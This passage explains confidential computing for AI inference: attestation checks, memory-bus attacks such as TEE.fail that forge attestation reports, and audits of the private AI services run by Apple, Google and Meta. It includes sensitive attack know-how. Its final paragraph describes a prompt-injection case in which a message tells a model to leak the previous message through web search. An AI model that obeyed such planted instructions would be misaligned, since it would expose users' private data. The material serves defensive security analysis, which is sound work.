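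| Processor's security level | Up to date | The processor is genuine but lacks fixes for known flaws | Decide by policy; a cautious clinic would stop |
| Connection key | Hash matches the one in the processor's report | Someone between the clinic and the CVM has substituted a key | Stop |

The signature check in the first row has to come first, because the rest of the report proves nothing if the signature is false. Most failures will probably have innocent causes, mainly software updates. Staff who see a warning after every update may learn to click past it, so the clinic's software should block the letter automatically when a check fails.

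A single "passed" can also hide a problem. Intel's sample token, which combines the results for the processor and the GPUs, shows the GPUs passing overall but marks the processor "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. The processor's security level dates from May 2025, 13 months before the token. A clinic that read only the GPU result would miss this. The token is an illustration, but a real one would have the same structure. Intel's signature on a token does not mean the machine meets the clinic's standards.

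When a model is spread over several GPUs, every GPU has to pass, because each holds intermediate results that an attacker might use to rebuild the letter. In another of Intel's samples, the first GPU passes but the second fails because its driver and VBIOS versions don't match their reference files, so the overall result is "false". The operator can see from the details that the second GPU failed, take it out of service and try again with the others.

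NVIDIA treats a certificate hold differently from other types of revocation, by including a warning message in the result. The clinic's policy should refuse a GPU whose certificate is on hold until NVIDIA lifts the hold, because the company presumably had a reason for suspending the certificate.

### What can still go wrong after a pass

A matching hash identifies the program but doesn't show what the program does with the letter. The hypothetical server's published code, for example, logged every prompt. The expected hash for the software in the CVM has to come from the AI provider or from someone who has examined the provider's code.

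The report also normally describes the machine at launch. If an attacker exploits a bug in the inference server a week later and takes control of it, the launch measurements stay the same, and a new report with a new challenge would still pass. In Intel's sample, the last of the four registers, which is available for recording programs that start later, contains only zeros. Nothing was recorded there, so the report would look the same whatever programs the machine had started after boot.

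NVIDIA's advice on repeating attestation is mixed. In a 2026 article on the speed of its confidential GPUs, NVIDIA calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event", but its H100 release notes recommend performing it regularly. Regular checks would catch a restart with different software, a newly revoked certificate or a newly discovered flaw in the processor. They would not catch the break-in at the inference server. The GPU's firmware is less exposed to this problem because the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset.

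Finally, the procedure relies on the chip makers. NVIDIA makes the GPU, installs its key, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. If NVIDIA signed malicious firmware and published matching values, the GPU would pass every check in the table, even with a local verifier. Intel and AMD have similar power over their processors.

A manufacturer can also fail unintentionally. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the process that installs the keys could forge evidence. They describe two ways to give a device its key. The factory can generate the key outside the device and copy it in, in which case it has to protect the key at every step, or the device can generate the key itself and never reveal it. NVIDIA states that it fuses the signing key into the GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host, but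 this could be true of either method.

The clinic's checks also assume that no one has extracted the chip's key and that the GPU's report came from the GPU that will process the letter. An operator with physical control of the machine may be able to violate both assumptions.

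## Forged and borrowed evidence when the attacker holds the machine

The clinic's checks all depend on signatures. If an operator steals a signing key, or presents a report that came from another machine, every check can pass while the letter goes to an unprotected server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix announced that they had done both. Their attack, TEE.fail, needs physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000.

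### Why encrypted memory gives away repeated values

A server's main memory consists of modules that plug into slots on the motherboard. Someone with access to the machine can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot and record all the data that passes between them. On a protected machine the recording contains only ciphertext, but the way the processor produces that ciphertext has a weakness.

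Intel's server processors use a method called AES-XTS, which encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. Leaving out a small adjustment for the block's position, the calculation is

ciphertext = E(K1, plaintext ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where T = E(K2, address).

E is encryption, K1 and K2 are secret keys, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. The same text encrypts differently at different addresses because the formula includes the address. Nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same text twice to the same address produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

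Suppose a program keeps a block of memory that always contains either "yes" or "no". Someone watching the bus sees only two ciphertexts for that block, however often it changes. If they learn from another clue what the block contained once, they can read it from then on. Intel (2025), in a technical paper on its memory protections, acknowledges that an attacker who sees the ciphertext repeatedly can build a dictionary for each address, matching ciphertexts to contents. The encryption keeps data confidential only from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, for example by resetting the machine and copying what is left in memory.

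The encryption between the CVM and the GPU doesn't have this weakness, because AES-GCM uses a new counter value for every message. On personal computers, Intel's earlier Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines, also varied its memory encryption with every write. But the processor has to store and protect these counters. If each 64-byte line of memory needed an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte integrity tag, a terabyte of memory would need another 250 GB for counters and tags. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up the stronger method when it moved SGX to servers, to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

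### From repeated values to a forged report

Repeated values are dangerous because of how programs sign data. With ECDSA, a common signature method, the program picks a new secret number k for each signature and works through it a few bits at a time, fetching one entry from a small table at each step. At 5 bits per step, a 256-bit k takes 52 steps, each with 32 possible entries. An observer who recognizes the ciphertext of each entry can recover k piece by piece instead of guessing among 2^256 possibilities.

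The finished signature contains two numbers, r and s, that anyone may see. The private key d then follows from

d = (s × k − h) / r,

where h is the hash of the signed message and the arithmetic is modulo a published number. Programmers write such code to take the same time whatever the key, which defeats attackers who measure time but not attackers who recognize values. Chuang and colleagues had to watch only one signing operation to get an Intel attestation key.

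On an Intel server, SGX and TDX reports both depend on a small Intel program that holds a key Intel has certified for that particular processor. The program uses this key to certify another key, which signs the reports. The researchers extracted the certified key from a machine that Intel's verification rated "UpToDate", its highest rating, and used it to certify their own signing key. They could then sign any report they liked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs, adds that one of the forged TDX reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed with the highest rating.

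A forged report passes all the clinic's checks on the processor. Its certificates lead to Intel, its security level is current, and the forger fills in the rest, including the clinic's new challenge, the published hash of the software and the forger's own connection key. The machine that receives the letter could be an ordinary server with no protection.

The GPU's report is a separate obstacle, which the researchers got past without stealing a GPU's key by presenting an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. A GPU report identifies the GPU and includes the customer's challenge, but nothing in it tied the GPU to a particular CVM. A report containing a new challenge therefore shows only that some genuine GPU signed it recently. An operator with access to a genuine confidential GPU anywhere could forward the challenge to that GPU and return its report.

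In practice, an attacker probably has to forge the processor's report in order to borrow a GPU's report. If the processor's report is genuine, the clinic knows which software in the CVM asked for the GPU's report, and a careful developer can make that software accept only the GPU with which it shares session keys. Once the processor's report is forged, the clinic has no reason to believe that this software is running.

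Chuang and colleagues tested the combination on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running packaged programs inside TDX. One hosts Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine text with runnable code), and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection. A person typing a prompt into the front end would have had valid evidence that it was confidential, even though the machine did not protect it. The demonstration shows that the attack works against the verification software, but it doesn't show whether any operator has used it on customers.

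The researchers also extracted a private key directly from a protected program belonging to Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential, and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. They didn't need Intel's certified key for this. The private key for the clinic's connection is also in the CVM's memory, so an operator might be able to extract it in a similar way and read the letter even though the machine's attestation is genuine.

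AMD's newest processors fared somewhat better. AMD's Zen 5 server chips have a feature that hides a CVM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device attached to the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from the encryption library OpenSSL inside a CVM on a machine with this feature, but they don't report extracting the key that signs AMD's own reports.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

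Earlier estimates put the cost of tapping a server's memory at about $170,000, a figure that Chuang and colleagues trace to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019). That attack tracked the addresses sent over the memory bus, because SGX does not encrypt them. Newer attacks also exploit the data on the bus, using equipment that costs a small fraction as much.

Two of these attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came out a few weeks before TEE.fail and work on DDR4, the older generation of memory. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only records traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, changes it. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. The times in the table come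 from the Ritual engineer's post.

| Attack | Memory | Access needed | Cost and time | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Physical, to fit a recording device | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | The key that signs SGX reports; forged reports that passed Intel's verification software |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Limited physical access to the motherboard, to fit a device that redirects traffic | Under €50; time not given | Intel SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and writing of protected SGX memory; replay of encrypted memory |
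| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Physical, to fit a recording device; control of the host's operating system | Under $1,000; about 15 minutes | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Intel's certified key and any report the attacker wants; signing keys from a program in an AMD CVM |

Control of the host sounds like a high bar, but the operator already has it.

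### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD accept the results but don't regard them as flaws in their products. Intel says that its memory encryption isn't meant to protect against attacks with an interposer, and that it won't issue a CVE, the industry's identifier for a recognized vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published on the day of the researchers' announcement, keeps that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks outside the protection it offers.

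The companies stated these limits in advance, Intel in a 2021 paper on SGX and AMD in its technical paper on SEV-SNP. For physical attacks, Intel's later paper rates the protection of confidentiality as "partial" and lists no protection against replayed data. A customer who read these documents would have known that the hardware alone could not withstand an attacker with a probe.

Customers buy confidential computing to protect themselves from the operator, who has physical access to the machines. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reproduces a typical description of a TEE as able to keep the cloud provider from seeing the computation. Many customers would take that to include a provider who physically tampers with the machine. Chuang and colleagues found the gap between expected and actual protection widest in blockchain networks, which let anyone with a valid report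 join from any location, so the attacker could be someone running a server at home.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the operator as one person. The hardware protects the letter from a network intruder or a remote administrator, since neither can fit an interposer. A technician in the data centre could, so protection against technicians depends on locks, cameras and colleagues. Current hardware does not stop the company itself from tampering with its machines. So on these servers, the clinic's claim that only the named software could read the letter holds only if nobody has tampered with the machine.

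The Ritual engineer thinks a physical attack inside a large data centre is unlikely because it is conspicuous. Somebody has to get the equipment past guards and biometric checks, install it on a running system and come back for the data. A government that orders a cloud company to cooperate, and to keep quiet about it, doesn't need an interposer. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025. Glaze thinks removing the host from the trust boundary is the wrong goal and says the technology should make compelled disclosure technically too difficult. Current hardware can plausibly serve that purpose, which is much more modest than the one in most advertisements.

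### Changing the encryption

The most direct remedy would be memory encryption that gives a different result each time it encrypts the same data. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors with an update, so this remedy needs new chips. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for them.

Some of Intel's recent processors can attach a 28-bit integrity value to every 64-byte line of memory. An attacker who altered a line at random would have about a 1 in 268 million chance of going undetected. Intel says this provides additional protection against attacks such as Battering RAM. It does little against TEE.fail, which only needs to read memory, and it doesn't stop an attacker from putting back an old line together with its old integrity value. The integrity value also takes up space otherwise used for error correction,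 so turning the feature on makes memory less reliable.

*SecDDR* (2022) proposed protecting the connection between the processor and the memory modules. They would agree on a new key whenever the machine starts or someone replaces a module, and use it to protect the integrity codes on the bus. This would require changes to both the processor and the memory modules.

In the meantime, software can help by mixing a new random value into sensitive data on every write, though this uses extra memory. Intel warns that adding a random value only once just makes the attacker's dictionary larger. Randomizing every write could protect a few signing keys, but a developer would have to find every secret worth protecting, including those in other people's libraries.

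### Tying the GPU and the connection to the CVM

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one way to guard against a borrowed GPU report. The CVM collects the GPU's report and places it in a field of the TDX report that software can fill in, so Intel's signature covers both. This protection fails if an attacker can forge Intel's signature, because the attacker could then put any GPU's report in that field.

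On a machine with a genuine processor report, trusted I/O should stop an attacker from borrowing a report from a GPU in another building, because that report would not match the device at the other end of the encrypted link. Intel (2026) advertises its version, TDX Connect, as "end-to-end protection" for AI workloads. But trusted I/O doesn't change the memory encryption, and a forged processor report could claim that trusted I/O was on.

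The same kind of substitution can happen on the clinic's connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a client that checks the server's web certificate and its attestation, but not whether they belong to the same endpoint. An attacker could then read the letter and forward it to the genuine service, and the clinic would get a correct summary from the right model and notice nothing. The clinic's check of the connection key prevents this, unless the attacker has stolen one of the keys involved.

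### Proving who holds the machine

Most of the work in 2026 has gone into proving that a machine is physically secure. Intel's certificate ties each certified key to the identity of one processor, so a forged report still identifies the chip the key came from. A customer with a list of chips in well-guarded data centres can therefore reject a report signed with a key from any other chip, even if the rest of the report looks valid.

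*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from July, describes Intel's version. The owner of a server, such as a cloud company, signs a statement that a particular platform belongs to it, and the customer compares the platform's identity in that statement with the one in the attestation. The Ritual engineer had complained in the post that the tools for this did not exist yet. By September, Sakurai was describing the scheme as part of Intel's attestation software.

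Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a similar scheme that also covers AMD and Arm processors. The scheme added about 5 milliseconds to the check of a TDX report. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) instead ties the CVM's report to the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component, to show that both come from the same machine. Sakurai cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for getting a signed statement from a TPM, though either delay is negligible if the clinic checks once per connection. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies, uses human witnesses to confirm where a machine is, which is slow but doesn't require the owner's signature.

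According to the Ritual engineer, Microsoft's Azure provides a certificate showing that a CVM runs in its cloud, but Google's standard TDX machines had no equivalent signature, so anybody could run Google's published firmware on their own server and get a report that looked like one from Google. The post mentions unfinished work at Google to change this. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't show where a GPU is either.

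A statement of ownership is only as reliable as the owner's honesty and physical security. If the clinic's AI provider owns its servers, its signature adds nothing, because the provider is the one the clinic wants to keep out. If the provider rents the servers from a cloud company that signs for them, a dishonest provider would need help from someone inside the cloud company's data centre. The clinic still has to trust the cloud company not to tamper with its own machines, but the two companies are less likely to cheat together than either is to cheat alone.

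### When a key has already leaked

An attacker needs access to a server only once. A technician, or somebody who handled the server before its delivery, could extract the certified key in 15 minutes and remove the device. The chip would then enter service in a guarded data centre, and its owner would endorse it. The attacker could use the stolen key anywhere to forge reports that carry an identity on the clinic's list. Sakurai's scheme explicitly excludes compromised supply chains and leaves owners to secure their own purchasing.

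Resetting the processor's SGX identity before use would help. The Ritual engineer explains that the platform then has a new identity, so old endorsements no longer apply to it and forgeries under the old identity fail. Intel's scheme uses this replaceable identity, while Sakurai's uses a permanent one and lists resettable identities as future work. Endorsements also need to expire or be revoked. Intel's tool makes them last five years by default, so a server sold after two years would stay endorsed for another three unless the owner revoked the endorsement and the clinic checked for revocation.

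Intel can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft, which a forged report doesn't reveal. Intel normally responds to a flaw by having operators install an update, and attestation then distinguishes the updated machines from the rest. But TEE.fail worked on machines that were already up to date, and no update can fix the flaw it exploits.

An attacker may be able to forge a report from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors without opening the server or even entering the building. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes using only software to extract the secret from which a Milan chip derives its report-signing keys. The chip derives a new signing key after each security update, but someone who has the secret could presumably derive that key too. A clinic whose provider uses these processors could then receive a forged report showing that all the updates are in place.

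## Knowing what the measured software does with the data

Even if the attestation report is genuine, comes from the right machine and contains the hash that the AI provider published, the clinic still doesn't know that the software sends the letter nowhere else (premise 5). The hypothetical server that logged every prompt would pass the same checks. To rule out such a program, outsiders have to be able to examine the software behind the hash, and the clinic's computer has to refuse any software they can't examine.

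### From a hash to a program that people can read

Source code is the text that programmers write. A reader can search it for lines that write to a file or open a network connection. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, called a binary. The server runs the binary, and the measurement covers it. An operator could publish harmless source code but compile a version with an added line that copies prompts.

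A reproducible build closes this gap. Anyone who compiles the published source code with the same tools gets the same binary, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. Ordinary builds aren't reproducible, because compilers and packaging tools often record the time, a folder name or the order in which the machine listed the files. If an outsider's hash doesn't match, they can't tell whether the cause is a harmless timestamp or a hidden line of code that copies letters. To make a build reproducible, developers have to remove every variation and publish the exact versions of their tools. Even then, everyone has to trust the compiler, which could add instructions that the source code doesn't contain.

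An outsider who has the binary can also translate its machine instructions back into a readable form. This shows what runs, but it takes far more skill and time than reading source code.

A transparency log is a public, append-only record of software releases. Many logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes neighbouring entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left at the top. Changing or deleting any entry changes the top hash, so people who keep earlier top hashes can detect it. Proving that a release is in a log of about a million entries takes 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree (2^20 ≈ 1.05 million), which is 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A log doesn't show whether a release is safe, but it prevents the operator from secretly giving one customer a special version or later denying having released it.

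Finally, the clinic's software has to check that the log contains the hash from the attestation report, and refuse to send the letter if it doesn't. If any of these pieces is missing, a dishonest operator can get around the others.

| Missing piece | How a dishonest operator could still copy the letter |
|---|---|
| Readable source code or binary | Log a harmful program that nobody outside can examine |
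| Reproducible build, when only source code is public | Publish harmless source code and run something else |
| Transparency log | Run a harmful version for one customer on one afternoon, and show everybody else the clean one |
| Client that refuses unlogged software | Run a program that isn't in the log |
| People who examine the releases | Publish everything, including the line that copies letters, and hope that nobody reads it |

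Even the complete set of measures works mainly by deterrence. If a reviewer finds the harmful line of code a month after its release, it is too late to protect the letters from that month.

The client that checks the log is also software, and its supplier could remove the check. The maker of a phone app could do this in an update. A web page gives weaker protection because the browser fetches the page's code from the provider on each visit, so the provider could leave out the check for one visitor.

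### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in June 2024, handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that are too demanding for the device. Apple set five requirements for it:

- Stateless computation: the service uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical means enforce the protection, which must not depend on outside components such as load balancers.
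- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no interface through which they could bypass the protection, even during an outage.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one particular user without attempting a broad attack on the whole system.
- Verifiable transparency: researchers can check Apple's promises, and can confirm that the software they inspected is the software in use.

A request goes through these steps.

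1. The device asks a load balancer for servers, which Apple calls nodes. The load balancer returns a small group that are probably free, without learning who is asking.
2. The device checks each node's certificate and attestation, and drops any node whose measurements don't match a release in the public log.
3. It encrypts the prompt and the settings, and encrypts the key to the public keys of the remaining nodes only.
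4. The request travels through a relay that another company runs, which hides the device's internet address from Apple. A single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
5. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the reply and deletes the data.

The small group of nodes in step 1 limits the damage from a tampered machine. Suppose an attacker has tampered with one node in a thousand, and a device encrypts its request to 10 nodes chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is tampered is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could offer tampered nodes more often. But because the load balancer doesn't know whose request it is handling, the attacker would have to do this to everyone, and Apple says statistical audits of the selection can reveal it. Anonymous routing hides only the sender. The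 clinic's letter contains the patient's name, so an attacker who decrypted it would know whom it concerned.

To enforce its ban on privileged access, Apple builds the nodes without debugging tools or a remote shell (a command line for controlling a machine from a distance). Each node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and nobody can add code while the node is running. The Secure Enclave, a security processor inside Apple's chips, creates new random keys for the data disk at each restart and doesn't keep the old ones, so anything a program wrote there by mistake becomes unreadable.

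Apple committed to publishing the software image of every production release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. A release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders can examine it. The images include unencrypted copies of two components that matter for security, the Secure Enclave's operating system and the bootloader. Apple also announced a Virtual Research Environment, which lets researchers simulate a node on a Mac and run a version of its software with only the changes that the simulation needs.

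Much of the system stays closed. Apple promised to publish only some of the security-critical source code, too little for an outsider to rebuild an image, so researchers have to work from binaries. A simulated node also can't reveal a flaw in Apple's server chips. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected soon after the announcement that an entirely custom and proprietary system makes outside audits significantly more complex. Publishing the binaries partly answers this objection, because researchers can at least study the software that runs.

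Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid one of the security firm's researchers $150,000 for finding a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute, CVE-2026-20685. In a path traversal, an attacker supplies a file name containing instructions to move up through the folders, so the program reaches a file outside the folder it should stay in. Because such a flaw is part of the genuine software, a vulnerable release would pass every check of its hash.

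In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google Cloud, outside Apple's data centres for the first time. The new nodes use Intel processors with TDX, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), Apple still decides which software its devices accept. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview. It also planned to publish all the binaries and give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode, which would go beyond simulation.

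Apple designed the chips, ran the buildings and wrote the software for its own nodes, whereas no single company does all three on Google Cloud. But Google's staff can physically reach the machines, so the memory attacks described earlier become a risk again. To counter them, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, so a forged report from an unlisted machine should fail. Any component that could leak user data also needs attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key should not be enough to forge a report. The protection this adds depends on which two vendors are used, because Google makes one of the chips and also holds the machines.

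### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes how Pixel phones use the service for suggestions from the Magic Cue feature and summaries of recordings. The models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and the servers that pass requests to them run inside TEEs on ordinary processors.

Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review the system between April and September 2025. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) describe a design in which the phone does much less checking than an iPhone and relies on Google's systems to check Google's servers. The phone encrypts its request to a public key that comes with its software. An internal Google service called Keystore holds the private key and uses it only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, which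 manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against Google as a whole. Google could have Borg Prime issue false tokens to a modified server that copied the data. They argue that Google could get the data anyway, because it builds the TPUs and could add a way to extract it. This is correct, but altering a chip takes far longer than issuing a false token and leaves physical evidence. Apple also builds its own chips, and its devices still check the public log.

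Google publishes the hashes of its server programs in a ledger before the programs handle requests. At the time of the review, however, only auditors with access to Google's internal systems could check the running software against the ledger. The written procedure didn't explain how to confirm that the signing keys were the right ones, so entries signed with a malicious key would have passed. It was also unclear whether the ledger covered configuration files that might contain security settings. Google said future versions would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the binaries, and that its reward programme for reported flaws would cover the service.

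### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, which means Meta's servers can't summarize them. With Private Processing, the phone sends the messages to a TEE when the user asks for a summary or for help with writing. Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

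Here the app itself verifies AMD's signature on the attestation report and then looks for a signature from Cloudflare, which keeps a log of Meta's releases. The public key for checking Cloudflare's signature is built into the app. The signatures are numbered consecutively, and each has an expiry date. According to a footnote in Meta's paper, the log doesn't use a Merkle tree. An observer can spot a gap in the numbers. But if Cloudflare signed two releases under the same number and showed only one, the log wouldn't reveal it, so the arrangement depends on Cloudflare's honesty.

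Meta makes the binaries available to eligible researchers but keeps the models and system prompts private. System prompts are standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text. Meta says none of the private material is code. This was less certain when Trail of Bits reviewed the service before its launch, because Meta then stored its models as pickle files, which use a Python format that can run code when opened. A private model could therefore have brought unpublished code into the TEE. Meta now uses a format that holds only the weights.

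Outsiders can't rebuild Meta's images from public source code. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, the full report of the Trail of Bits review, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) recommended that Meta publish as much source code as possible and work towards reproducible builds. They also asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it. Meta updates the base image weekly, and each version expires within weeks. But Meta may hold back an image for 90 days or more if it contains a security fix that a supplier wants to keep secret for now, so the image could enter and leave service before any researcher sees it. Hess and colleagues suggested that Meta pay an independent reviewer in such cases to examine the changes and report publicly.

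### What the auditors found

The table compares the two reviews that give a full breakdown of their findings. By the end of its review, Trail of Bits had recorded Meta's fixes. NCC Group listed each of its findings on Google as "reported", and Google said it was working on them.

| Severity | Trail of Bits on Meta | NCC Group on Google |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 (6 fixed, 2 partly fixed) | 0 |
| Medium | 4 (all fixed) | 3 |
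| Low | 4 (1 fixed, 3 not fixed) | 4 |
| Informational | 12 (5 fixed, 2 partly fixed, 5 not fixed) | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 11 |

The two reviews don't establish that Google's system is safer than Meta's. Trail of Bits ran Meta's virtual machines under modified hypervisors, as a hostile operator would, and many of the flaws it found were in the defences against the host. NCC Group's review for Google excluded the AMD platform on which the protected servers run, and relied on Google's explanations for several parts that the reviewers couldn't test. The two firms also use different scales.

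Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the flaws in Meta's system. Two of them involved data that the machine loaded without measuring it.

The measurement did not cover a file of settings called environment variables. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code into each program that starts. A malicious employee could have used it to add code that recorded every message, and the attestation would still have matched the published release. Meta now accepts only safe characters in these settings and rejects the dangerous variables.

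The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, in which the host describes the machine's hardware to the operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have described a nonexistent device and caused the operating system to give it access to protected memory. Meta's new bootloader checks the tables. Both flaws would have defeated even a perfect chain of source code, reproducible builds and logs, because that chain covers only what the machine measures.

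The other two flaws were in the app's checks. The app accepted the security patch level that the processor's firmware reported for itself, so compromised old firmware could report a current patch level. The app now takes the patch level from AMD's signed certificate. The attestation report also didn't include a fresh random value from the phone. An attacker who once broke into a TEE and stole its report and connection key could have run a fake server anywhere and received users' messages indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random value from each new connection in the report.

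The three medium-severity findings on anonymity show that routing can identify people even when the software is sound. The relay hides a phone's internet address, but the phone encrypts its request with a key from Meta. If Meta gave one user a unique key, that key would identify the user. The network company Fastly now distributes the keys, so Meta can't choose which user gets which key.

Trail of Bits also found that the servers running the language models didn't check the GPU's attestation. According to Meta's 2026 paper, the virtual machine now checks the GPU at startup and shuts down if the check fails. But one of the high-severity problems had no complete software fix, because a stolen AMD key could let a machine outside Meta's data centres pose as one of Meta's. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorized processors in the external log.

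NCC Group separately reviewed WhatsApp's summaries. CyberInsider reports that the review took 115 person-days and reached a broadly favourable verdict, with warnings about critical dependencies. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings, which makes 49 for the two reviews of WhatsApp together. Both firms were working for Meta, but the number of serious flaws they reported is good evidence that they weren't simply endorsing the product. The flaws are also a reason for caution about services that have published no audit, since Trail of Bits expects other developers to make the same mistakes.

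### Logs, crash reports and remote debugging

Engineers need to know why a machine failed even when they can't look inside it, so every service sends some information out. On an ordinary server, a log message might read "could not summarize letter for" followed by a patient's name.

Google removes the variable parts of such messages. Its programs carry a tag wherever they handle user data, and the logging system deletes everything except the fixed text that the programmer wrote. In the example, the name would be deleted and the rest would stay. Meta instead lets out only messages that match a list of approved patterns, and this list is part of the measured image. If an engineer at Meta forgets to approve a pattern, the company loses a useful message, but a pattern that is too broad would let private text through. At Google, a name may get out if an engineer forgets a tag. Google says that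 automated tests look for such errors but that it can't rule them out.

Meta's machines also run without any filtering from launch until they create their connection keys and tie them to the attestation. No user could have sent a message by then, so the only private data that could leak is the machine's own secrets. Once filtering starts, the machine can't return to the unfiltered state.

A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory from the moment it failed, and it could contain the whole letter. Google turned these dumps off for the three programs that handle user data. To test this, NCC Group watched over a shared screen while Google made each program crash, and no dump appeared. This is weaker evidence than a test that outsiders can repeat. The program that runs the models also had two settings for sending dumps to another machine, which Google says collect only technical details. Developers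 could still read the program's error messages after a crash, which NCC Group rated as informational because Google's filtering appeared to remove sensitive data. The reviewers couldn't establish that no other Google program received user data.

Meta has disabled remote logins to its protected machines and replaced them with a diagnostic program that accepts a fixed set of queries. Meta limits how often staff can run some of these queries, because many small measurements could together reveal something about a user. Crash reports leave out any part of a crashed program's memory that the reporting tool can't match to known code, since it may contain user data. The diagnostic program is part of the measured image, so a researcher with the binary can see every query it accepts.

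Private data can also leave through ordinary traffic between servers. NCC Group reviewed more than 370 connections that Google's three programs are allowed to make to other internal services and found few obvious privacy problems, but it had little time for each connection and some of the documentation was missing. Google's list of permitted connections is meant to prevent accidents, and Google acknowledges that a malicious program could ignore it. Meta has removed the network interfaces from its protected machines and passes all traffic through a few controlled channels, which leaves a reviewer less to examine.

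### Abuse checks and tools that send data out

OpenAI keeps logs of its ordinary service to look for abuse, but a protected service can't do that without giving up confidentiality. Google and Meta do at least some of the checking inside the TEE. At Google, a protected server filters each reply for violations of company policy and for copyrighted text. Meta uses text classifiers and hides the size of the traffic to and from them so that its staff can't infer the result. A service built like this can refuse a request without revealing to the company who made it, so privacy conflicts with monitoring for misuse.

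Tools are harder to reconcile with premise 5, because their purpose is to send something out. When a WhatsApp user asks about recent news, the model in the TEE may write a web search query. The query leaves the TEE as plaintext and passes through Meta's ordinary servers to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five searches, doesn't attach the user's identity, shows the user the exact query, and lets users turn searching off.

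These limits allow up to 500 characters to leave per prompt, about a twentieth of the clinic's letter, and a single search can hold a patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis. Showing the user the search afterwards reveals such a leak but doesn't prevent it. Whether a search includes these details depends largely on the model and the system prompt that Meta keeps private, so a researcher could read every published line of code and still not know whether the model tends to include names.

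Meta's paper is inconsistent about the danger of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that the model reads). Its list of threats states that prompt injection can't expose data to outsiders, because features on Private Processing share no data with anyone else. Yet its section on web search gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of searches. The second statement is more realistic, because if a WhatsApp message told the model to search for the contents of the previous message, the data could leave through an approved channel while the measured software worked exactly as published.

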